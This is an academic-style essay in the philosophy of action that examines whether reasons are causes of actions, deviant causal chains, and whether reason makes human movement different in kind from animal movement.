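When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers held that the reason for an action could not be its cause. Wittgenstein's followers had persuaded them that giving a person's reason makes sense of what she did, and that this is different from saying what caused it. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions but thought they also cause them. His position became so widely accepted that, as Queloz (2018) notes, the philosopher Scott Sehon has called it "a central dogma in many circles within philosophy of mind".

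### The logical-connection argument

The main argument against treating reasons as causes rests on David Hume's principle that cause and effect must be distinct existences, as Cam (1978) describes it in *The Logical Connection Argument*. A spark and a fire are distinct in this sense, because someone who had never seen a fire could not deduce from studying the spark that one would follow. In *Free Action* (1961), A. I. Melden argued that a reason and an action are not distinct. His example is a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. The driver wouldn't be signalling intentionally if he didn't intend to signal, and nobody can say what his intention is without mentioning signalling. Melden concluded that the connection between reason and action is logical and therefore not causal.

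The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rebuts this argument with the example of sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, so the word is logically tied to the cause. But the exposure and the burn are still two separate things, and the first causes the second.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. In *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, Raatikainen reconstructs it from von Wright's 1971 book. Von Wright explained actions by a practical syllogism, an inference from an intention and a belief to an action. The woman intends to get her father's medicine and thinks she can't get it unless she walks to the pharmacy, so she sets out to walk there. According to von Wright, we can verify the premises of such an inference only by verifying its conclusion, and vice versa.

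Suppose the woman says she intends to get the medicine today. She knows that walking is the only way, nothing prevents her, and she hasn't forgotten, but she stays in her chair until the pharmacy shuts. We would start to doubt that she intended to go. And if we see her legs moving along Mill Street, we can't tell that she is setting out for the medicine until we know what she intends. We can examine a spark and a fire separately, but when we find out what she intends and what she is doing, we seem to be finding out one thing. If so, her intention can't cause her action, because they aren't two separate things.

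Two further differences strengthen the argument. Her father's illness counts in favour of the walk, whereas a spark doesn't count in favour of a fire. Also, no law seems to connect reasons with actions, since many people with a sick father and a prescription stay at home.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), begins by defining a "primary reason" for acting as a pair of mental states, a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action, under a given description, is of that kind. The woman has a pro attitude towards doing whatever will get her father his medicine, and believes that going to the pharmacy will do so. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes, social conventions and passing whims. They need not involve thinking the action worthwhile. Davidson imagines a man who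 has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but has never believed, even when he gives in, that it would be worth doing.

Many of Davidson's opponents could accept all of this. He disagrees with them about cases in which someone has a reason for an action and performs it, but not for that reason.

Suppose the woman's doctor has told her to take a walk every day. She wants to follow the advice, and she knows that going to the pharmacy on foot would count, so she has two primary reasons for the same walk. But she has ignored the doctor for months, and today she goes only for the medicine. It is true that she went out and that she wanted the exercise, but false that she went out because she wanted the exercise. The two desires justify the walk equally well and make it equally intelligible to a neighbour, so neither of these features can determine which desire she acted on. Davidson answers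 that her desire for the medicine, together with her belief about the pharmacy, caused the walk, and her desire for exercise did not.

Davidson's challenge is the demand for a non-causal account of the difference between having a reason for an action and acting for that reason. Kietzmann (2022) points out in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. Davidson knew of Melden's rival account, on which a reason explains an action by placing it in a larger pattern. In Melden's example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, and raises his arm. But all of this could also be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend, so the pattern shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm without showing that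 he raised it for that reason.

Davidson replies to the logical-connection argument by separating events from descriptions of them. If one event causes another, it does so however we describe them, but a causal explanation works only under suitable descriptions. Suppose that page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane and page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune* reports a catastrophe that the hurricane caused. Then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but describing them that way doesn't explain the catastrophe. Descriptions of a cause and its effect can also be logically linked. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause. So a logical link between "wanting to fetch the medicine" and "fetching the medicine" doesn't show that the wanting and the fetching are one thing.

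This answers Melden's argument, but von Wright's concerns how we find out about intentions. Davidson says that we can't define a desire by the actions it would justify, because there are other, equally essential signs of it, such as feelings. The woman's worry at noon, her telephone call to the surgery and her irritation when a visitor delays her are all evidence that she wants the medicine, and they would be evidence even if she broke her ankle on the doorstep. Von Wright may still be right that we would withdraw the claim that she intended to go if she sat at home all day for no reason. If so, intentions and actions are not, as a general rule, independent, but this intention could still have caused this walk.

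Davidson points out that we can know that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. He thinks that some law must cover the case, but it need not mention rocks or windows, and the law covering an action need not mention reasons. Raatikainen goes further and argues that causation doesn't require a law connecting the two kinds of event. On the interventionist theory, which descends from von Wright's own account of causation, one event causes another if an intervention that removed the first would also have removed the second. If a king would not have declared war without believing that his neighbour was planning an invasion, that belief was a cause of the war. Together, Davidson's and Raatikainen's replies answer most of the argument that reasons cannot be causes.

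### Anomalous monism

Davidson kept the requirement of a law, which led him to a theory of how mind and body are related. In "Mental Events" (1970), he accepts three principles that appear to conflict.

- Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
- Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two.
- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

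A strict law has no exceptions and no qualifications such as "other things being equal". If the woman notices at half past five that the pharmacy shuts at six, and this causes her legs to move, some strict law must cover the noticing and the movement. Yet there are no strict laws about noticing things.

Davidson resolves the conflict by applying the distinction between events and descriptions again. A law covers events only under certain descriptions. Since no strict law uses mental descriptions, the law that covers the noticing must use physical ones. The noticing therefore has a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson calls this view anomalous monism. It is a monism because every mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event, and anomalous because no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones.

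Davidson bases his case for the third principle on how we attribute beliefs. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he answers "Yes" when asked. This test works only if he understands English, means to answer and isn't joking, and each of these conditions introduces another mental term. Similarly, the woman's belief that the pharmacy is open will lead her to go there only if she wants something there, doesn't expect a delivery, and so on without end. We also have to find her largely consistent and largely right about the world, or we can't tell what she believes. (Davidson came to doubt whether dogs, which have no language, have any beliefs.) Physicists don't have to interpret a planet's movements as reasonable. Davidson therefore expects the mental and physical vocabularies to stay only loosely connected, however much anyone learns about the brain.

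On this theory, a single event is both a bodily movement and an action. The walk falls under physical laws when we describe it as the motion of a body of a certain mass. When we describe it as fetching medicine, we can ask whether it was sensible, and whether it would have been foolish if she knew the shop was shut. Davidson allows that mental features may depend on physical ones, in that two events exactly alike physically could not differ mentally. He still thinks someone could know the entire physical history of the world and be unable to predict a single mental event under its mental description.

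Davidson assumes the second principle, that causes and effects fall under strict laws, and his argument that mental events are physical depends on it. If Raatikainen is right that causes don't need such laws, the argument fails, although the woman's reasons may still have caused her walk.

*Functional Explanations* (2014) raises a different worry. If the descriptions that mention an agent's reasons play no part in the causal explanation of what she does, it is hard to see how Davidson has answered his opponents. The event of her wanting the medicine may have caused the walk, but perhaps only because of its electrical and chemical features. Davidson can reply that "because she wanted the medicine" picks out the right cause, just as "the event on page 5" picks out the hurricane. But "because she wanted the medicine" also explains the walk, whereas "the event on page 5" doesn't explain the catastrophe.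 Davidson's distinction between causes and descriptions doesn't account for this difference, and it raises the question whether the explanation by reasons competes with the electrical and chemical one.

### Causation "in the right way"

Davidson found the best-known difficulty for the causal theory of action, the view that a movement is an action because mental states caused it in the right way. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. They gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hold to loosen, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

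The case damages Davidson's answer to his own challenge. Suppose the woman's wish for exercise makes her feel guilty, and the guilt makes her so restless that she gets up, sees the prescription on the table and goes out for the medicine. Her wish for exercise is one of the causes of her walk, but she didn't go for the exercise. To say which reason she acted on, Davidson has to say that it caused the walk in the right way. In 1963 he hoped that somebody would be able to define the right way, but by 1973 he despaired of spelling it out.

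The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to do so. Alfred Mele suggests that in a genuine action, forming an intention is the proximate cause of what the agent does, with nothing relevant in between. That rules out the climber, who never formed an intention to let go. But we can alter the example so that he does form the intention, and is so horrified by it that his hands open before he can carry it out. A defender could reply that the horror comes between the intention and the movement, but would then need to explain why horror matters when the nerve signals that come between them in every ordinary action don't.

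Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and Michael Smith, require the movement to be sensitive to what the task demands. A man letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently if the rope had been stickier, and would have undone a safety latch if one had held the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would not have adjusted in either case. The woman passes this test, since she would go round by the church if roadworks closed Mill Street. This seems the most promising proposal, but it is probably not enough. A scientist who read her intentions and worked her muscles by remote control might make her legs respond to every obstacle, and it would be far from clear that she was the one walking.

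Harry Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look only at what happens before an action. For him, the agent's guidance of the movement while it is happening is what matters. This describes the difference between the woman and the climber well, but it works as a definition of action only if someone can explain guidance without relying on the idea of an agent doing something on purpose.

Deviance can also occur after the agent has acted. Davidson takes an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Requiring events to roughly follow the agent's plan helps here, because the man didn't plan the stampede. It doesn't help with the climber, because in his case the deviance occurs before he has done anything.

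None of these proposals has won general agreement. Their failure would defeat any attempt to define intentional action in terms of movements, mental states and causation. Davidson had given up on such a definition but still held that a reason must cause an action in order to explain it. These positions are consistent, because a cause can be necessary even if nobody can say what else is needed.

### Where is the agent?

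Some critics think the theory goes wrong earlier, because it mentions beliefs, desires and moving limbs but no agent. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, calls this the problem of disappearing agents. He quotes Richard Taylor, who argued that if I literally cause something, the real cause can't be a state or event that is not identical with me. On this view, if a desire moves the woman's legs, she is merely the place where this happens.

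A causal theorist may reply that the question is confused, because for a person to act just is for her beliefs and desires to cause her movements in the right way, as water just is H₂O. Davidson gives a similar answer to critics who feared that causes turn people into victims. He says that some causes have no agent behind them, including the states of a person that make her actions free and intentional. McAdam thinks this reply is too quick, since we can still ask whether the theory fits our ordinary beliefs about action, such as the belief that people control what they do.

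Michael Bratman and David Velleman try to restore the agent's role by giving more weight to planning and reflection. McAdam objects that the problem arises just as much for reaching for food, which other animals also do. He uses a football team as a model. When a receiver carries the ball into the end zone, the team scores, because the rules make the player's run count for the whole team. Similarly, he argues, desire has the function of moving the whole animal towards its good, so when a desire moves the woman, she moves herself. The comparison shows that what a part does can count as something the whole does. But a team has written rules, and McAdam has to find a substitute for them in the nature of living things.

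Douglas Lavin objects to the causal theory's account of an action as a mere event caused by a state of mind. The woman gets to the pharmacy by walking down Mill Street, and she walks down Mill Street partly by crossing at the lights. If everything she did had smaller parts that she did as means to the larger ones, her reasoning would extend to every part of the walk, and there would be no mere event left for a mental state to cause. So the causal theorist needs what philosophers call basic actions, which an agent performs without doing anything else as a means. Taking a step might be one. Lavin questions whether there must be any such actions. He also thinks that assuming them distorts our relation to our own actions as they progress, because the agent's thought would start a basic action but have no part in how it unfolded.

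This is a good objection to a theory on which an intention only starts the movement. It is weaker against Frankfurt's version, in which the agent guides the movement throughout. Most people also have no idea what their ankles do during a step, so it isn't obvious that reasoning about means goes down as far as Lavin needs. Neither he nor Taylor answers Davidson's challenge with these arguments. Even if the walk contains no bare movement and the woman herself is its cause, we still need to explain what makes it true that she went for the medicine and not for the exercise.

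### Answering the challenge without causes

Kietzmann finds one answer in Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge. The reason the woman acts on is the one she knows without observing herself. If someone asked why she was walking, she would say "For the medicine" and wouldn't mention the exercise. Self-deception is the difficulty for this answer. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty and sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, but his real reason is to appear generous.

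In his later work, von Wright dealt with such cases by looking at the agent's whole life. He took the reason someone acts on to be the one that best fits her character, her other actions and, where possible, her own account of herself. Kietzmann thinks that Davidson also decides what people's reasons are in this way, and that causes play no part in his method. This is a fair description of how we find out someone's reasons, but it leaves open what makes a reason the one she acted on. Von Wright says that when Adrian comes to accept the less flattering story, he connects his action with his motives in a new way, and does not discover a connection that was already there. This is hard to believe, because it seems that Adrian was showing off all along and that the new story fits better for that reason.

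Sehon's answer is that reason explanations are teleological: they cite the goal towards which the agent directed her behaviour, not an earlier state that produced it. On Stoutland's account of the view in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Joan goes to the kitchen to get a glass of wine, and we work out her goal by asking what she would have done in other circumstances. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of Sehon's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the central test, which is whether the agent would have behaved differently, other things being equal, if reaching the goal had required it. We can tell that the woman's goal was the medicine because she would have driven if the only pharmacy that had it were ten miles away, and would have stayed at home if the walk had offered only exercise.

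Stoutland objects that not every reason is a goal. He waves at a friend because the friend waved at him, not to achieve something. A harder case for Sehon is one where the woman goes out only for the medicine but would have gone out for the exercise if there had been no prescription, so it is false that she would have stayed at home without it. Causal theorists who rely on such counterfactuals have a similar problem with backup causes. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, judges the dispute a stalemate, because the causal theorists have no causal account of deviance and the teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations.

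The thesis *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* suggests that both supporters and opponents of the causal theory need the further idea that some reasons move a person more strongly than others, and that opponents are equally entitled to it. Whether opponents are entitled to it depends on what "more strongly" means. If it means that one reason was more effective in getting the person out of the door, the idea already sounds causal.

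Of these replies, Sehon's comes closest to meeting the challenge. He identifies a difference between the two reasons that holds whether or not anyone has noticed it, and in ordinary cases his account gives the right result. But the difference is that the woman's walk depended on one reason and not the other, and on the interventionist theory Raatikainen defends, such dependence is causation. Sehon insists that the dependence rests on her goals and not on causes. Stoutland thinks Sehon can say this only because he reserves "causal" for explanations by general laws, as in physics. Stoutland himself now accepts a wider sense in which many everyday explanations of action are causal.

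Davidson's challenge therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Alvarez, in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013), separates the claim that reason explanations are causal from the claim that reasons are mental states or events that cause bodily movements. When she waters her plants at dusk, she says, her reason is the fact that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. She must know this fact to act on it, but her knowing it is not her reason. Similarly, the woman's reason may be that her father needs the medicine, which is a fact about him and not a state of her mind. She would have stayed at home if she hadn't known this, and we can call that dependence causal without treating her walk as a bare movement caused by a mental event.

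## The view that reason makes human movement different in kind

Some philosophers hold that reason shapes a human being's power of movement itself, so a human's walk is not a dog's walk with thoughts added. They reject a picture that fits naturally with Davidson's account, in which the woman and her dog share a power of movement and the woman also has reasons, which set that power going. For Davidson, her walk is an action because a desire and a belief caused it, and her legs might have moved in just the same way from some other cause.

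The philosopher Matthew Boyle supplied the usual names for the two positions. On the additive view, humans have the same powers of perception and desire as other animals, and reason is a further power that checks and controls them. On the transformative view, which Boyle defends, reason changes what human perception, desire and movement are. Ward, in *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, compares the additive view to a plain cupcake with chocolate frosting, and the transformative view to a cupcake with the chocolate baked in.

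On the transformative view, the woman's walk would be of the rational kind even if her errand were foolish, because "rational" here is the opposite of "non-rational", not of "irrational", as Marcus explains in *Rational Agency*. She need not have deliberated about it either, since Marcus thinks that most human action isn't preceded by deliberation. He claims that she exercises the same capacities when she walks without deliberating as when she stops to ask whether she ought to go.

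### One soul or two

In the thirteenth century this was a dispute about souls. Aquinas opposed a view he associated with Plato, that a human being has one soul that senses and desires, as an animal's does, and another that thinks. Vogler finds Aquinas's reason for rejecting this view in a passage on the resurrection of the dead, from a late work. Aquinas called the soul the "substantial form" of a living body, meaning what makes it one living thing. If the woman's body had already been a complete living animal when her intellect joined it, her intellect would have altered an existing animal, as a coat of paint alters a wall, and she would be an animal that happened to think. But Aquinas held that the human soul is what makes a human being exist in the first place, so the soul by which she thinks must also be the soul by which she lives, senses and moves.

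Aquinas wrote that the sensitive part of a human being is nobler than that of a brute because it is joined to a nobler form. But he also thought that an animal's powers sometimes share somewhat in reason. A sheep can recognise a wolf as hostile, although hostility has no colour or smell, and an animal may leave something pleasant and endure pain to fight for a victory. Vogler concludes that we should not expect a sharp boundary between the cleverest things animals do and the simplest things people do, even if the two differ in kind.

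Aquinas's account of substantial forms, if accepted, gives a good reason to believe in a single soul. Someone who doesn't accept it can object that a child who learns to read gains a new power without becoming a new kind of thing, and ask why thinking should be different. Boyle, who acknowledges in a footnote that he modelled his objections on Aquinas's, tries to reach a similar conclusion without the metaphysics.

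### Boyle's two problems

In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), Boyle argues that additive views face two difficulties, each resembling a classic problem for Descartes. One, which he calls the Interaction Problem, is to explain how reason can engage with perceptions and desires that have nothing to do with reason, much as Descartes had to explain how an immaterial mind could move a body.

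1. If reason is an added power, then the woman's desires are what they would be in an animal that could not reflect.
2. A desire of that sort pulls her towards something, as hunger pulls the dog, but it is not a consideration that she could weigh.
3. When she acts on a desire, she is not simply giving way to a pull. She treats what she wants as a reason for going.
4. A power of reason that stood outside her desires could notice the pull and resist it or let it through, but could not find a reason in it.

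Conclusion: the additive view cannot explain how people act on their desires.

Ward makes the same point about perception. He and a dog called Nelly can both see a doughnut on his desk and use what they see to get it. But seeing the doughnut also justifies Ward in believing that it is there. On the transformative view this is easy to explain, because he can judge the same thing he sees, that there is a doughnut on the desk. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who thought that people share their basic bodily skills with animals and infants, admitted that he still had to explain how perception without concepts becomes something that can justify a belief.

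The additive theorist's best reply is to deny that animal perception and desire are so limited. If the dog can see that its bowl is full, it already knows a fact, and a creature that could also reason might use that fact as a premise without first converting its perception into something reason can use. The Interaction Problem is therefore serious mainly for those who think that animal minds contain only sensations and urges, and no knowledge of the animal's surroundings.

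Boyle's Unity Problem concerns the word "I".

1. On the additive view, the perceiving and wanting that go on in the woman are those of an animal, and they would be complete without her power to reflect.
2. Her power to reflect monitors and regulates what this animal believes and does.
3. Monitoring and regulating a creature doesn't make anyone identical with it. A rider does both to a horse.
4. Yet the woman thinks "I am hungry" and not "it is hungry", and she is entitled to.

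Conclusion: the additive view has to explain this entitlement, and a description of two separate powers doesn't do so.

Aquinas avoided this problem. In a commentary on St Paul that Vogler quotes, he says that the soul is only part of a human being, and that "my soul is not I". On his view, the woman has no inner overseer who could observe the animal's hunger and wonder whose it was.

An additive theorist could try to say something similar. The woman is a single organism that can both see and hear, and nobody asks why the one who hears should call the one who sees "I". If reflecting is just another of this organism's abilities, there seems to be as little reason to ask why the one who reflects should call the one who is hungry "I". Boyle can answer that this explains why the thinker and the hungry animal are the same, but not what entitles her to think of the hunger as hers without having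 to find out that it is. It is fair to demand an explanation of this, but the demand is more pressing for philosophers who describe reason as a supervisor than for those who describe it as one more animal ability.

### What language does to an intention

Boyle says little about what the change consists in. One possible answer is that people know what they are doing and animals don't. Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, attributes versions of this answer to Boyle and to Martin Gustafsson, both of whom connect practical knowledge specifically with rational creatures. Marcus disagrees. He thinks Anscombe's stalking cat knows what it is doing, although it can't express this knowledge.

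Marcus starts his argument with the heart's right ventricle, which fails at its job if it doesn't pump blood to the lungs, though nobody supposes that it intends to pump it. Animals differ from ventricles because perception guides what they do, and so they know things. Marcus adds that a creature can act in the light of a fact only if it knows that fact. If the dog goes round a chair because it is on its way to its bowl, it is acting in the light of the fact that it is on its way there, so it must know that it is.

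Marcus has shown that the dog knows where its bowl is, but it is less clear that the dog also knows what it is doing. The dog plainly perceives the chair and the bowl, and being on its way to the bowl does explain the detour. But an explanation can mention a fact that the creature knows nothing about, as Marcus allows when he says that the ventricle does one thing because it is doing another.

Marcus looks for the difference between human and animal intention in what people can do by saying what they intend. Richard Moran and Martin Stone, in a study of Anscombe's phrase "expression of intention", distinguish a person's act of expressing a state of mind from behaviour that merely shows it. When the woman says to her father that she is going to fetch his medicine, she is telling him what she will do rather than giving him a clue to her state of mind, and he can hold her to it.

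Gustafsson thinks that this ability changes what an intention can be. People use language to set goals for themselves, whereas biology and surroundings determine what an animal pursues. A person can therefore have an intention without doing anything about it. The woman may decide on Monday to collect the medicine on Thursday, and she still intends to go while she works, sleeps and forgets about it for hours at a time. Marcus agrees with Gustafsson that an animal's intention exists only in what the animal does. A cat held back from a mouse can still intend to catch it, but only because struggling and waiting to pounce are ways of trying. Marcus explains the difference by saying that a human intention is a judgment that something is to be done. Like other judgments, it can last while the person thinks about something else, and she can later recall it and ask whether it was wise.

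Marcus then applies this to means and ends. The woman and the dog both generally take the steps their aims require, but he thinks they do so for different reasons. He imagines a man boarding the last train to St Louis when the airport and the roads are closed. A friend urges him not to take the train, but doesn't want him to cancel the trip. The man cannot follow this advice because he understands that nobody reaches an end without the necessary means. A dog doesn't understand this principle. It takes the necessary step because its aim does not exist apart from its behaviour, so if it stopped doing what it believed the aim required, it would no longer have that aim.

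It follows that only a creature with language can fail to do what it knows its own aims require. In Marcus's example, Alan, a graduate student, has spent ten years on a dissertation and will get his dream job if he submits it in the morning. At three o'clock, in despair over the last changes, he pours a pot of coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. Marcus thinks it most plausible that Alan still wants the job and still knows that he needs the laptop, but has lost sight of both. A dog torn between its food and a stranger at the door may waver, but on Marcus's account it can't act against an aim that it still has but has lost sight of. Some philosophers, such as Stephen Finlay, deny that people can do this either, and would say that Alan had given up his aim or lost his knowledge. Marcus replies that even then, people and animals would keep their means and ends together in different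 ways.

The woman can wait three days to act on an intention, which seems to be a large difference between her and most animals. But this is a difference in what she can intend before she sets out. Once she is on Mill Street, her intention guides her walking much as the dog's guides its trotting, and Marcus needs to show that her walking differs too.

In *Rational Agency*, he tries to do so by denying that her judgment and her walk are two things, one of which produces the other. On this view, her walking because her father needs the medicine just is her judging that his need makes the walk the thing to do. If this is right, it answers Davidson's challenge. The woman could use the exercise, but she isn't walking for that reason, since she doesn't judge that the exercise is what makes the walk worth doing today. The view would also explain how she knows her reason without observing herself,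 since she would only have to know her own judgment. A dog that can't make such judgments couldn't walk in this way.

Marcus concedes that this conflicts with the usual idea of causation, on which thinking that one thing depends on another doesn't make it so. Self-deception is an even more awkward problem for him. Adrian gave money to Betty to look generous, but he sincerely thought her need was what justified the gift. On Marcus's account, it seems he must have given it because of her need. Marcus could say that Adrian also judged, without admitting it, that looking generous was worth the money. But then Adrian couldn't simply report his judgments, which would weaken the explanation of how people know their reasons.

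### Does the dog walk in the same sense?

"The woman and her dog walked to the park" is an ordinary sentence, and people don't normally hear it as a pun on "walked". Yet if reason changes what walking is, the word may seem to mean one thing for the woman and another for the dog. McLear (2022), in *Rationality*, says that on Boyle's version of the view there is no single sense in which a human and a dog both perceive the fruit on a tree.

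Boyle replies with an idea from Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, that what two species of a genus have in common takes a different form in each. Chess and football are both games in the same sense of the word, but there is no separate activity of playing a game to which one adds a board and the other a ball. Michael Thompson, whom Vogler quotes, makes the related point that even saying a cat is drinking milk relies on some idea of what counts as drinking for an animal like that. On this reply, the woman and the dog both walk, each in the way that belongs to its own form of life.

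This answers the charge of ambiguity, but it may not show that reason makes human movement different in kind. Vogler herself says that human digestion differs from a horse's and that a dog's heart and lungs work differently from ours. If every species has its own form of walking, the woman's walk differs from the dog's and the dog's differs from the horse's, and we still need to know why reason makes a deeper difference than hooves do. The reply also leaves open what we mean when we say that a dog ran downstairs because its master called. Marcus calls this the most significant challenge for his side and doubts that the view will win many supporters until someone meets it.

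A sharper objection comes from *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a talk at Washington University in St Louis. It distinguishes people's ability to gain knowledge through their senses from their ability to reflect on what they perceive. The talk argues that if animals do not perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all. Since some animals do perceive, it concludes that the transformative view is false.

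A defender of the view will reject the first step, since two species of perception would both be perception. Vogler goes further and thinks that we understand animal perception entirely by analogy with the human case, which is the most complete. Even so, the distinction between knowing and reflecting somewhat weakens the view. When the woman and the dog look across the kitchen and see that the bowl is full, both learn the same fact by looking, and both would be wrong in the same way if the bowl held only a picture of food. The woman can also ask whether to trust her eyes, which the dog can't do. This ability is important, but it isn't obvious that it makes her seeing different in kind.

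McLear offers a way out that gives up part of Boyle's position. He separates three claims that transformative theorists usually run together:

- Reason is not simply added to a stock of independent powers.
- Nobody can say what perception and desire are in a rational animal without mentioning reason.
- Reason affects when these powers operate and what they deliver.

McLear accepts all of this except the claim that reason is part of what the powers are. In his view, reason might change how a human being's animal powers operate without changing their nature, just as bubble wrap keeps a crystal glass from shattering when someone knocks it without making the glass any less fragile. McLear finds this moderate view in Kant, who often wrote of the conflict between the animal and the human in us. Such a conflict would be surprising if reason had transformed the animal side.

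On the moderate view, the woman would have the same power of movement as other animals but use it differently because she can think about where she is going. Boyle could object that this brings back the Interaction Problem, since desires whose nature does not depend on reason must still somehow give her reasons. McLear relies here on attention, arguing that for Kant rational beings differ from other animals in their control over what they attend to. The woman may smell bread as she passes a bakery, just as her dog would, but keep her mind on the pharmacy. This control seems enough to explain how reason guides a walk, but it is more doubtful whether it explains how an appetite can count as a reason.

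### Creeping rationalism

The transformative view may also count too many capacities as rational. In *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, Hegarty (2025) notes that some supporters of the view call a capacity rational if the question "Why?" applies to some of its exercises. They also hold that the natural sciences cannot fully explain rational capacities, because rational states justify one another and those sciences have no place for justification. But "Why?" applies to walking across a room and to deliberately holding one's breath. On this view, then, walking and breathing would be rational capacities that physiology and medicine could never fully explain. Hegarty thinks this would be surprising, and warns that even processes within the body might come to count as rational.

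Vogler considers a similar objection, that her reading of Aquinas would commit her to a transformative theory of digestion or kidney function. She replies that a single soul can organise many powers that do not all work in the same way. Her reading does not require the heart to reason, only to belong to a unified creature, whose state of mind can affect her health and whose indigestion can affect her thinking.

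This works for digestion, which nobody does for a reason, but less well for breathing. The woman breathes all night without any reason, and can hold her breath on purpose when a lorry passes. Saying that only the deliberate cases exercise a rational capacity is circular if "deliberate" just means "done through a rational capacity". And if one capacity for breathing works with reason by day and without it by night, reason doesn't seem to have changed the capacity itself. Hegarty argues that the promising ways of limiting the view are all either circular or at odds with its main commitments, and breathing shows how hard it is to avoid both faults. McLear's moderate version has less trouble with breathing, because it allows one power to operate under different conditions.

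### Habits, infants and sleepwalkers

Most of the woman's steps are habitual. Dreyfus took habit as evidence against the transformative view, since people tie shoelaces and go down stairs without thinking, and often do these things worse when they think about them. Ward discusses Dreyfus's example of the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch, who could no longer throw reliably once he began to attend to how he threw. Dreyfus argued that if the skill had already involved concepts, attending to them would not have ruined it.

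Ward follows the philosopher John McDowell in replying that food doesn't have to be eaten to be food. Likewise, an experience can be available for thought even if nobody is thinking about it, and a skill can suffer when its owner starts to think about what was available all along. When Ward and Nelly leap for a frisbee, neither of them reflects, but Ward could have asked himself whether this was a good way to catch it. This answers Dreyfus convincingly, but it doesn't quite establish that Ward's leap is different in kind, since an additive theorist can agree that he could have reflected and say that this is a fact about his other abilities. Marcus wants to apply the view even to idle movements such as stroking one's beard. He refuses to count these as the same acts that an animal might perform, but leaves the defence of this for another occasion.

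It is harder to say whether a one-year-old's walk differs in kind from a dog's, because she can't yet give reasons for it. According to Aquinas, the child has had a single intellectual soul since before her first step, so her walk is already a human walk, although she can't yet reason. Ward thinks that people acquire the relevant abilities by growing up in a culture where others ask for reasons and give them. On that account, her walk would at first be more like the dog's and would change in kind over the next few years, perhaps without any change in how her legs move. McLear notes that Kant distinguished having the capacity for reason from being rational, and described a human being as an animal that can make itself rational. This allows for gradual development, but makes it harder to maintain that reason has shaped the child's movements from the beginning.

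Sleepwalking is an even harder case for the transformative view. If the woman walked down Mill Street in her sleep, she would make no judgment that the walk was the thing to do, so on Marcus's account she would not be walking for a reason. She also couldn't step back and reflect while asleep, so Ward's reply about habit doesn't cover her. A defender of the view can say that she is exercising a rational power defectively, as someone who talks in her sleep is using a language she learned awake. But this fits talking, which nobody could do without having learned a language, better than it fits walking. The sleeping woman steps over the kerb and keeps her balance much as a dog would, and neither ability seems to depend on her being able to give reasons. It is easier to believe that she has a power of movement that reason usually guides but doesn't guide while she sleeps.

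The boundary might not fall between humans and other animals. Marcus says he is distinguishing two forms of agency, and would not mind if some animals turned out to have the rational one. He also thinks the difference reason makes is ultimately self-consciousness. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, argues that if any animals reason about means to their ends in ways that involve individual innovation, they are probably self-conscious. An animal that worked out a new route to its food, instead of repeating one it had learned, might then have the same form of agency as the woman, even though it could not tell anyone where it was going.

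## The view that dogs and humans act in the same basic sense

Boyle and Davidson start from human action and ask how much of it a dog can share. Other philosophers start from animals. Steward (2022) argues in *Animal Agency* that human agency is first of all a kind of animal agency, because people are animals. A theory of action that ignores the other kinds will probably be wrong about ours. On this view, the dog crossing the kitchen is doing something in the same basic sense as the woman on Mill Street. The woman can do much that the dog can't, but she doesn't need those further abilities to act.

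### Movers of their own bodies

According to the causal theory of action, the dog acts only if the right mental states caused its movements. Steward thinks that whether the dog acts is an easy question, and that the theory makes it hard. A bird building its first nest chooses moss and grass carefully, but may have no idea what the nest is for because it has never bred. If building requires an intention, and an intention requires knowing what one is doing, then perhaps the bird isn't building anything. Steward would rather question the theory than accept that conclusion.

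She takes her main example from Harry Frankfurt. A spider's legs move as it crosses the ground. Then a child ties strings to the legs and makes them move in exactly the same way. The spider moves its legs only in the first case, and this seems to be the same as the difference between raising an arm and having someone else lift it. We can see the difference without knowing whether spiders have beliefs. Similarly, we can tell without a theory of canine belief whether the dog is walking across the kitchen or a child is dragging it across the tiles by its lead.

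Steward also counts absent-minded scratching and fiddling with jewellery as actions, although the person does not intend to do these things and perhaps does not even want to. A causal theorist could respond by requiring only simpler mental causes, so that it would be enough for an animal to see something, want it and try to get it. Steward prefers a more radical change, which treats the whole animal, rather than a state inside it, as the source of the movement.

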